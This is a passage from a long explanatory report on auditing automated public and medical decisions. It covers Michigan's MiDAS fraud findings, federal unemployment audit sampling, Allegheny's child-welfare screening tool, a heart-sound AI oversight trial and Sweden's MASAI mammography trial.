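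A separate class action reached the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The court ruled that people can usually sue the state for money when its officers violate their rights under the Michigan constitution (ACLU of Michigan, *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*). A federal appeals court sharply criticised the system but held that the agency's leaders shouldn't have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*). Printing a director's name on every form had identified someone as nominally responsible, but it didn't prevent the harm or make her personally liable for it.

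### How the weekly audits work

BAM grew out of a study of benefit payments in six metropolitan areas in 1979 and 1980, which found far more errors than states had been reporting. The federal government made the audits mandatory in 1987 and added denied claims in 2001. The rules are in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Operations Handbook* (2009).

Each state investigates at least 480 paid weeks of benefits a year, or 360 in the ten states with the smallest workloads. It also investigates 150 denials of each of three types: monetary (the claimant earned too little to qualify), separation (based on how the job ended) and nonseparation (based on anything else, such as failing to look for work). In a normal week, a larger state samples about nine payments and three denials of each type.

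Software picks the cases at a fixed interval from a random starting point. In the handbook's example, a state needs four cases from a list of 118, so the interval is 29.5. The random start is record 8, so the software also takes records 38, 67 and 97. Fraud investigators may follow tips, but auditors can't swap a selected case for a more suspicious one, because the sample would then no longer represent the other claims.

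The audit unit must not report to any unit whose work it checks, and those units cannot block its corrections. If the units disagree, a higher authority decides. Every year, regional offices of the U.S. Department of Labor review how each state runs its audits.

Investigators contact claimants, employers and anyone else with relevant information, and they verify facts independently even when the original decision looks sound. They must try every available means, whereas ordinary claims staff need only make reasonable attempts. The department estimates that each investigation takes 10.2 hours, so 930 cases would take about 9,500 hours, the work of four or five full-time employees. When a supervisor signs off a case, the system records whether the supervisor reviewed it first. Few sign-off procedures record this, and it would have made Cigna's scorecards more informative.

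### What counts as an error, and what the audits find

For paid claims, the main measure is the improper payment rate, which is overpayments plus underpayments, divided by total payments. It leaves out overpayments and underpayments that state law no longer allows anyone to change. For denials, the measure is the share of claimants whom the state wrongly denied. Investigators also record the cause of each error and who was responsible, so the state can fix faults that affect many claims. *Workers Denied* (2025), from NELP, a group that campaigns for workers' rights, explains how to use the results to check a state's record on improper denials.

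In the year to June 2023, investigators found errors in 3,751 of 23,311 paid cases, or 16%, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement B*. The true share could be slightly lower, because some cases may contain more than one of the errors counted. The document gives a total of 38.99% because it adds the percentages for two groups instead of dividing their combined errors by their combined cases. Error rates by dollar amount vary widely between states. For the three years to June 2022, Ballotpedia's *Unemployment insurance fraud in Michigan* gives 18.9% for Michigan, 5.8% for Hawaii and 43.8% for Virginia.

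The error rate in that total was 14% for claimants who answered the auditors' questionnaire and 25% for those who didn't. Failing to answer is therefore a weak sign of error, but investigators found no error in about three quarters of the cases where claimants didn't answer, and many of the errors they did find would not have been fraud. MiDAS sent its questionnaires only to people whose records already showed a discrepancy, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't support treating every unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

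The audits are weaker for denials because people who have been refused benefits are harder to reach. In the department's 2023 reporting year, investigators had no interview or questionnaire from the claimant in 19% of paid cases, compared with 43% to 57% of denials, depending on the type of denial. They relied instead on agency records, employers and others. Such an audit can easily miss an error in the agency's record if only the claimant knows why the record is wrong.

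### Did the samples include fraud findings?

The audit rules from the MiDAS years suggest that most of the fraud findings were outside the samples, but they don't prove it. Auditors use the sample of paid claims to check whether an original payment was correct, not whether a later accusation about it was. The samples of denials cover new decisions but exclude redeterminations, in which an agency revises an earlier decision. They also exclude overpayment notices about earnings that the claimant hasn't contested.

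Both exclusions closely match how MiDAS worked. It reexamined old claims, and the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, appear in its log as "redetermination issued". People who never saw the questionnaire never contested the earnings. But unreported income was a listed ground for nonseparation denials, so some findings could have entered the samples on that ground. The list had no category for fraud. The department's more recent list includes "identity theft/fraud", but that category is narrower than the accusations MiDAS made about wages and job separations.

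Even a fraud finding sampled for audit might have passed, because auditors must judge cases by the state's law and written policy. If Michigan's written policy treated an unanswered questionnaire as intentional fraud, an auditor could have confirmed that nobody had answered and marked the finding correct. To catch MiDAS's errors, auditors would have had to ask what evidence there was that the person had lied.

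Mendyk's log could have helped show whether anyone had reviewed her case at all. An agency witness thought an examiner had made the fraud findings against her. But each step in the log was labeled "batch", which meant an automatic change, and the steps followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

### What a sample of 480 can and can't show

Suppose a state audits $n$ random cases and finds errors in a share $p$ of them. The 95% margin of error is approximately

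$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 480 cases and a 10% error rate, the margin of error is 2.7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7.3% and 12.7%. If the state repeated the audit many times with new samples, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The total number of claims hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 480 cases give about the same margin for a state with five million claims as for one with 500,000. BAM's main rates measure money and use weights, so their margins differ somewhat from the formula's result.

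The formula fails when an audit finds no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. The upper limit in that case is the highest error rate at which a clean sample would still have a 5% chance of occurring. It is the solution to $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is close to $3/n$, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. No errors in 300 cases puts the upper limit near 1%. No errors in 30 cases rules out only error rates above roughly 10%, which is weak evidence that a system is accurate.

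An audit needs fewer cases to detect a fault than to measure how often it occurs. If a fraction $p$ of decisions are wrong, a sample of $n$ decisions has a $1-(1-p)^n$ chance of including at least one error. With an error rate of 0.5%, a sample of 480 has a 91% chance of including an error. It will include only two or three on average, though, which is too few to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from 1%.

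| Cases audited | Margin if 10% are wrong | Upper limit if none are wrong | Chance of seeing an error if 0.5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.8 points | 2.0% | 53% |
| 300 | 3.4 points | 1.0% | 78% |
| 480 | 2.7 points | 0.6% | 91% |
| 1,920 | 1.3 points | 0.2% | over 99% |

All of this assumes that auditors recognise errors. If they miss half of them, a true error rate of 10% will look like 5%, and a larger sample won't correct the estimate. The same arithmetic applies to bias audits of hiring tools and to a bank's comparison of its model's predictions with actual outcomes.

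### Rare decisions need their own sample

Suppose that fraud findings make up 2% of a state's decisions and that the state audits 480 decisions of all kinds. The sample will contain about ten fraud findings, though by chance it could easily contain five or fifteen. If 10% of fraud findings are wrong, there is a 35% chance that ten cases include no errors. Even if the audit found no errors in ten cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate would be about 26%.

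The overall error rate can obscure a sharp rise in errors in such a small group. If 10% of ordinary decisions are wrong and the error rate for fraud findings rises from 10% to 85%, as bad as MiDAS, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 11.5%, well within the 2.7-point margin. An analyst who read only the overall rate would see nothing unusual, but one who checked the ten fraud cases separately would see eight or nine errors and report the problem.

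Stratified sampling solves this by dividing decisions into types and drawing a separate random sample from each. BAM samples denials this way, taking 150 of each type regardless of how common it is. In a sample of 150 fraud findings, an 85% error rate would have a margin of error of under six percentage points.

To calculate an overall rate from such samples, the auditor must weight each type by its share of all decisions. In the example, that gives $0.98 \times 10\% + 0.02 \times 85\% = 11.5\%$. Pooling the 480 ordinary decisions and 150 fraud findings without weighting would give 28%, because the pooled sample greatly overrepresents fraud findings.

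MiDAS made fraud findings by itself for 22 months, and so many were wrong that the separate sample could have been tiny. If auditors had drawn three fully automated findings a week, the number BAM draws for each type of denial, the first week's sample would have had a 99.7% chance of including a wrong one. After a month, they would have reviewed about twelve cases and found around ten of them wrong. At BAM's pace, this would have taken roughly 120 hours.

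When an organisation chooses which types of decision to sample separately, it should give more weight to the harm an error causes than to how common the decision is. A fraud finding that brings a fourfold penalty deserves its own sample even if such findings make up only 0.1% of decisions. If there are only a few dozen a year, the organisation can check them all.

### When to audit outside the schedule

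A fixed schedule suits faults that develop slowly. Michigan's problems were there from the start, and several events should have led to an extra audit before August 2015 or would have justified one:

- The agency introduced a new system. Before letting MiDAS send any notices, it could have had investigators decide the first hundred flagged cases without seeing the software's finding, and then compared the two.
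- The number of findings looked wrong to people who knew the work. Staff did eventually tell the director that the system was finding fraud too often, but a preset limit on weekly volume wouldn't have depended on someone speaking up.
- Judges rejected most of the fraud findings that people appealed, which was ample reason to pull a random sample of the cases that nobody appealed.
- Data or letters weren't arriving. The failed imports are one example. The post office also returned several of the agency's letters to Mendyk, who had moved, while the agency was taking her tax refunds and part of her wages.

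The organisation can also decide in advance how many errors in the regular sample will trigger an extra audit. With 120 cases a quarter and a usual error rate of 10%, an auditor expects 12 errors. Nineteen is a reasonable trigger, because chance alone will produce 19 or more only about once in thirty quarters. A lower limit would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. That is worthwhile when an extra audit takes 300 hours of work and a wrong decision can cost someone $28,000 in penalties.

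The extra audit should use a random sample of the suspect type of decision, and the organisation should agree beforehand what result will pause the system and who will pause it. Debt collection needs to stop when the system is paused. In Michigan, a unit that could see people disputing their debts had no authority to stop collection.

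## When the AI's advice is wrong: child welfare screeners and physicians

Michigan's investigators repeated many of the software's mistakes because they worked from the same averaged wages. Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had other information to draw on. When a fault produced wrong risk scores, they followed those scores less often than correct ones. But when an AI that helped physicians classify heart sounds began to fail, the physicians' accuracy fell too, and few of them noticed that anything had changed.

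### What the Allegheny tool scores and who can override it

Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports about children to investigate. When a teacher, doctor or relative makes a report, a call screener notes the allegations and looks up the family in a database that links child welfare, court, jail and other public records. The screener then runs the tool, which turns those records into a score from 1 to 20. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, so the score matters only for the other reports, which mostly allege neglect. These made up 85% of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

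For each child, the first version of the tool estimated the chance that the authorities would place the child outside the home and the chance that someone would report the child again. The screener saw the highest resulting score for any child in the report. The county later dropped the second estimate because a repeat report doesn't necessarily mean serious abuse or neglect. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool now estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. A high score therefore partly predicts what caseworkers and judges will do, which isn't quite the same as the danger to the child.

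The first version of the tool labeled a report "mandatory screen-in" if its placement score was 18 or more. The screener could still recommend against an investigation, but a supervisor had to approve. Today the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number if the score is at least 18 and the household includes a child under 16. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the tool recommends no investigation. The screener can override that recommendation without a supervisor's approval, so it is easier to investigate a low-scoring report than to decline to investigate a high-scoring one.

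Overriding the label took an extra step, but staff still accepted only 61% of automatic screen-ins between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

### A natural experiment with wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool's live database queries had sometimes returned zeros for facts that were on record, so a family with a long history in the child welfare system could look as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. The fault offered a rare chance to study how professionals respond to wrong advice in real cases, because deliberately showing them false scores for real children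 would have been unethical.

The data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the launch. The researchers left out calls without a displayed score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation.

Screeners clearly used the tool. The share of reports they sent for investigation stayed around 45%, but among those that deserved the mandatory label by the recalculated score, it rose from 58% to 71%. They were less ready to follow the wrong scores:

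- They sent 66% of all reports with a mandatory label for investigation, but only 57% of those that had the label because of the fault.
- Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.
- When a report should have had the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to choose it whatever score they saw, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

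The evidence for the underestimated scores is fairly convincing because later home visits supported the screeners' choices. In the 11-to-15 group, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so it couldn't have influenced them directly.

The evidence that screeners corrected for overestimated scores is weaker. A wrongly labelled report was still more likely than an average report to lead to an investigation (57% against 45%). Some of these families would have scored 16 or 17 with correct data and may well have needed a visit, so 57% isn't an error rate. But below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear tendency for screeners to discount a score that was too high. Screeners were apparently better at correcting for scores that were too low than for scores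 that were too high. The approval rule may have contributed, since it added work only for screeners who didn't want to investigate.

The study has other limits. Most wrong scores were close to the right ones, and Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the fault affected only a small fraction of reports. The errors were not randomly assigned. The recalculated scores also included some facts that changed after the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. If an investigation uncovered such a fact, the recalculated score would partly reflect the screener's decision to investigate and make that decision look better than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the false zeros.

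The screeners could also override a low score without realising that the tool was broken. A screener who heard an alarming call and read a long family history could send the case for investigation and think no more about the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. An output audit would have been more dependable. The county could have recalculated the previous day's scores every night and looked for differences, without taking the screeners' time.

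### The tool today

Allegheny County still uses the tool, according to its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. The best recent evidence on the tool's effects comes from Rittenhouse and colleagues, who compared reports before and after its introduction. Before the tool, screeners chose reports involving Black children for investigation 11 percentage points more often than reports involving White children. The tool reduced this gap by about 3 points and roughly halved the racial gap in removals from the home. Most of the effect came from high-scoring reports, for which the tool sets investigation as the default, so the default and the approval rule probably reduced the gaps more than the information in the score did. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool and still work with the county, so their findings call for some caution.

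Screeners have been less enthusiastic. In interviews summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, they said they didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out. Although screeners could and did override the score, some felt pressure to follow it or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

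The tool has also drawn legal scrutiny. Federal civil rights attorneys were considering its potential effects on people with disabilities, according to an Associated Press report carried by WESA (2023). In March 2026 a judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the county and six of its staff by Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who allege that the county took their baby because of their disabilities (WPXI, 2026). NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes what it considers needless removals of children, says the family's lawyers claim that a caseworker told the parents "the machine" had labelled them high-risk. If that is true, it contradicts the county's assurance that caseworkers never see the score.

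### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In Allegheny County, researchers had to reconstruct what the right advice would have been, but Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) could control the advice in their randomised experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was a working AI system. The researchers had told them that it was 96% accurate in validation tests.

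In fact, the researchers had scripted the advice. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had failed.

Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before answering. The other half first answered and rated their confidence, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this second procedure to help. Researchers call it cognitive forcing because it makes people examine the evidence before they can rely on the AI.

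Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

The group that judged first did no better overall, and in the last block it did worse, getting 52% correct against the other group's 65%. Given the group sizes (24 each) and the spread of scores, the 95% interval for the effect of judging first in that block runs from about 2 points better to about 27 points worse. The trial is decent evidence against a large benefit in that block, but it doesn't establish that judging first is harmful.

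The same group provides the clearest evidence that bad advice misled people. Their first answers, given before they saw the advice, stayed about equally accurate throughout, so neither harder recordings nor the mismatched displays can explain why their final answers became less accurate. The decline happened because they gave up correct answers to match the AI's advice, which by the end was always wrong.

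### Why judging first may not help

Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the physician should put the chance that the AI is right at

$$\frac{0.96 \times 0.20}{0.96 \times 0.20 + 0.04 \times 0.80} \approx 86\%.$$

Switching to the AI's answer is then sensible. If the AI's real accuracy has dropped to 50%, the same calculation gives 20%, and the physician should keep the original answer. The physician can't tell which situation applies just from having formed an independent opinion.

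Schlicker and colleagues found that participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI during the experiment, even though those answers hadn't become less accurate. They suspect that the 96% accuracy figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. Calling this automation bias is a little unfair to the participants, who had an outdated figure and couldn't check it because they never learned which answers had been right.

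Judging first has another use, though, which is to record how often people and the AI disagree. If a physician is right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $a$, and their errors are independent, they disagree with probability $h(1-a)+a(1-h)$. The table gives this probability for each of the four blocks, again assuming that physicians are right 80% of the time without help.

| AI accuracy | Expected disagreements for one physician (10 recordings) | Expected disagreements for 24 physicians (240 judgements) |
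|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 | 62 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 106 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 120 |
| 0% | 8.0 | 192 |

One physician whose disagreements rise from two or three to four or five could easily attribute the increase to a run of difficult recordings, but an analyst who sees the total rise from 62 to 106 would know that something had changed. Darapaneni and colleagues' advice to have reviewers record their own judgement first is therefore still good, provided that someone monitors the disagreements. Because this takes extra time on each case, an organisation might do it for a random tenth of cases.

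### Why the screeners seem to have done better

The findings differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people followed wrong advice less often than right advice, while Schlicker and colleagues asked whether people with bad advice did as well as people with none. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, participants ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time. Allegheny's staff followed 57% of the wrongly applied mandatory labels. These figures aren't directly comparable, since an investigation can be justified without the label, but they don't suggest that screeners were far more resistant to bad advice.

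The most important real difference between the two groups is probably their access to outside information. The screeners had the call, which the tool didn't use, and they could look up the correct version of the records it had misread. The physicians had only the recording, the place on the chest where it was made, and the patient's age group and sex. They couldn't examine the patient, check vital signs or order another test, so when they disagreed with the AI, they could only listen to the recording again.

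Experience may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they wonder whether later recruits would do as well. In the heart-sound trial, however, Schlicker and colleagues found similar results after accounting for professional experience. That isn't conclusive, since only 11 participants were experienced physicians and no participant had long experience of this task.

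Neither group got much feedback, so feedback doesn't explain the difference. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners generally didn't learn what happened to a family after their decision, except in some rare cases of death or near-death. More feedback might still improve both groups' performance because, as the calculation above suggests, people who learn how often the AI has recently been right can judge when to defer to it.

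The two systems also gave different kinds of advice. A risk score is one consideration among several, so a screener can accept it as accurate and still decide that another investigation would be pointless because one was done recently. The heart-sound AI classified each recording as "normal" or "abnormal", which was the same judgment the physician had to make, so a physician who disagreed had to conclude that the AI was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that researchers have mostly found over-reliance in diagnostic tasks, where there is a fact to discover, and excessive distrust in tasks that involve predicting what people will do.

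### Discriminatory advice

Wrong advice can also be discriminatory. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs.

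The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well. A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

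The warning didn't make people more careful. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overrode it in line with their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians. The EU Policy Lab (2024) reported in an earlier summary that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", so they may not have followed either system very often.

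Incentives help explain this, because the professionals earned money for choosing productive or trustworthy applicants and nothing for treating men and women equally. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing that guidance and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Showing them the data seems more promising, because someone who sees one pair of applicants at a time can't tell whether she had good reasons for choosing the man in nine pairs out of twelve.

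### Green's case against relying on overseers

The best-known general argument against relying on such reviewers is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by making it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility when things go wrong.

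Green drew partly on his own experiments. In one he ran with Chen in 2019, as Darapaneni and colleagues describe it, participants judged pretrial defendants with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the system. He didn't propose removing people from decisions.

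The Allegheny study is the most obvious counterexample to a strong reading of Green. Its screeners corrected some wrong scores in real cases, with some overrides requiring a supervisor's approval. But the office had experienced staff and good records, so its results may not carry over to a typical agency, and Green's demand for evidence would still apply to other agencies.

Another reply is that the value of oversight depends on what it is compared with. In the heart-sound trial, participants were more accurate than the AI in each of the last three blocks, reaching 58% when it got everything wrong. They provided valuable protection compared with letting the AI decide alone, but adding the AI made diagnosis worse than if physicians had worked alone. Schlicker and colleagues therefore ask organisations to specify whether oversight should beat the AI or merely avoid doing worse than an unaided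 person. A policy that requires "human oversight" without choosing between these can't be shown to have failed, which lends some support to Green's complaint.

Others defend oversight for reasons besides accuracy. Someone about to lose custody of a child or lose a benefit may have a legitimate interest in having a person hear her explanation, even if that reviewer makes as many mistakes as the software. This seems right, but it justifies oversight only where the reviewer really listens.

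Green's practical demand survives these replies. An organisation that relies on reviewers should be able to show how often they catch wrong advice.

### Planted test cases

Airport security has a way to measure this. Officers who X-ray luggage rarely see a real bomb, so their everyday work provides little evidence of whether they would recognise one. Threat image projection software occasionally inserts a stored image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the officer flags it, the software reveals that it was a test; otherwise, it reports a miss. Over time, the airport learns what share of planted threats each officer detects.

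An organisation that uses AI advice can do something similar with a case whose right answer it already knows:

1. It prepares a realistic case and attaches wrong advice to it.
2. It puts the case in a reviewer's normal queue, without any sign that it is a test.
3. It records whether the reviewer overrides the advice, and stops the decision before it takes effect.
4. It tells the reviewer the result, which also provides the feedback that both the screeners and the physicians lacked.

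The organisation also needs test cases with correct advice. A reviewer who rejects everything would have scored 100% in the last block of the heart-sound trial, but would also reject the correct advice of a working system. The organisation should report both the share of wrong advice that reviewers reject and the share of correct advice that they keep.

Test cases for a child welfare hotline should be entirely fictitious, because putting a false score on a real family's report would risk the harm that the review should prevent. Allegheny County's screeners make more than 80 decisions a day, so one planted report each working day would add a little over 1% to their work. After a year of about 250 wrong-advice tests, an observed detection rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If 20 screeners shared the tests, each would have had 12 or 13, and an individual rate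 of 80% would have a margin of more than 20 points. At that pace, the county could measure the office's overall detection rate but could not fairly rank or discipline individual screeners.

Preparing the test cases probably takes longer than reviewing them. At an hour each, 250 cases take about six weeks of one person's time, and the organisation has to keep replacing them because staff tell each other about them. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. Otherwise, the first test that somebody recognises may look like a trap. A planted case can also delay a real one, which matters more on a child abuse hotline than in a loan office.

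The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on how often errors occur. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The heart-sound AI made mistakes far more often than a hospital would normally tolerate, so physicians might catch a smaller share of errors in daily work. Radiologists in AI-supported cancer screening and people who approve an AI agent's actions all day also have to catch rare errors. A training session in which half of the advice is wrong will therefore probably overstate how well reviewers do in daily work. Occasional tests in their normal queue give a more realistic figure and may help keep them alert.

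Planted cases need an agreed right answer. A misread payslip has one, and so does a heart murmur that specialists have confirmed, but people may not agree on whether a hiring recommendation is fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the question of whether an overseer should apply the AI provider's definition of fairness or another one. It also notes that it is hard to prove the AI biased the overseer's decision if nobody agrees what an unbiased decision would have been. An employer can still plant pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, send the two applications in each pair to different reviewers, and compare the results over a few hundred pairs. This would measure whether its reviewers treat men and women alike, without anyone having to decide who deserved the job.

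## Breast cancer screening in Sweden: AI decides how many radiologists look

Errors in cancer screening are easier to confirm than errors in hiring, where people may never agree on whether a decision was right. A missed tumour usually comes to light later, when the woman notices a lump or her next mammogram reveals it. Swedish researchers relied on this in Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women. For half of them, an AI system's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two examined the images.

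### From double reading to triage

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 months to two years. Normally two radiologists read each one. They can clear the woman, recall her for further tests, or send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. At the Malmö unit where MASAI's radiologists worked, the second reader could see the first reader's assessment, so the two readings weren't fully independent.

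European guidelines recommend double reading, but it takes a lot of work. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for roughly every 2,300 second readings. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, so it makes sense to try to reserve the second reading for the women most likely to have cancer.

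In MASAI, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, and the score determined how the radiologists read it. The figures below come from the trial's interim safety analysis, which included about 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI score | Radiologists | AI marks on the image | Share of examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
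| 1–7 | One | No | 76% | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 16% | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 7% | 208 | 72.3 |

The marks highlighted suspicious areas. Radiologists first read the images without them and switched them on at the end, but they could see the overall score from the start. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% of women as extra high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall them unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. If the AI failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the images as usual.

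Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the risk score, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms if they knew a woman's risk was low and overlook fewer cancers if they knew it was high. The heart-sound trial showed how such influence can make physicians' decisions worse when the AI is wrong.

### When the score itself is wrong

This design has the same weakness as the 4% threshold at Ana's bank, because the score that may be wrong also determines how much review the case gets. If the AI overlooks a tumour and gives the examination a 3, only one radiologist looks at it, without any marks from the AI and knowing that cancer is very unlikely at that score. In earlier studies of the same AI version, cited by Lång and colleagues, 45% of the cancers that women discovered between screenings had a score of 10. The other 55% would have had only one reader in MASAI. Some of those tumours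 were probably invisible at the time, so a second reader wouldn't have caught them all.

The radiologists clearly didn't simply accept the AI's highest risk ratings. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women flagged as extra high risk, despite the instruction. Without these overrides, there would have been many more false alarms. But the recall figures alone can't establish that the radiologists were right to clear the other 61%. A programme could easily check this by looking up which of those women were later diagnosed with cancer.

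### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the hospital's image system randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

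| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who didn't have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after screening has cleared a woman, either before her next screening or within two years if she has no further screening. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that the screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

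The radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The increase in cancers found is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval is 9% to 51%. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. The researchers didn't measure the time saved, which could be less than 44% if the cases that still get two readers are harder to read.

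### Non-inferiority and the 12% reduction

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers test whether a new method could be worse than the old one by more than an agreed amount, called the margin. The MASAI team chose a margin of 20% for interval cancers, or about 35 more per 100,000 women than the double-reading group's rate. The team considered the saving in radiologists' work when setting the margin, and a patient might reasonably have preferred a stricter one.

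The AI group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers per woman as the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed. But the interval includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women. That is 21 fewer per 100,000, with a plausible range from 70 fewer to 28 more.

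Much of the coverage was less careful. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which credits *The Lancet*, presents the 12% reduction as an established effect. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly describes the reduction as nonsignificant. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes, 43 versus 59, but Gommers and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive, and the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

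The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of tumours, but doctors have diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group. Part of the gap may be chance. Some of the missing tumours in the double-reading group are probably growing slowly, and the next screening will find them. Others might never cause harm, and finding such tumours raises sensitivity without helping the woman. It is reassuring that both groups had only three cases of the lowest-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that is especially likely to be harmless.

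### Interval cancers as an output audit

A screening programme can learn what happened to the women it cleared, which a bank cannot do for the applicants it refused. Sweden's cancer registries record diagnoses, so the programme can match them against its list of screened women. It can therefore audit the output for every cleared case, rather than a sample as unemployment agencies do. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* calls the interval cancer rate a key quality indicator for screening programmes.

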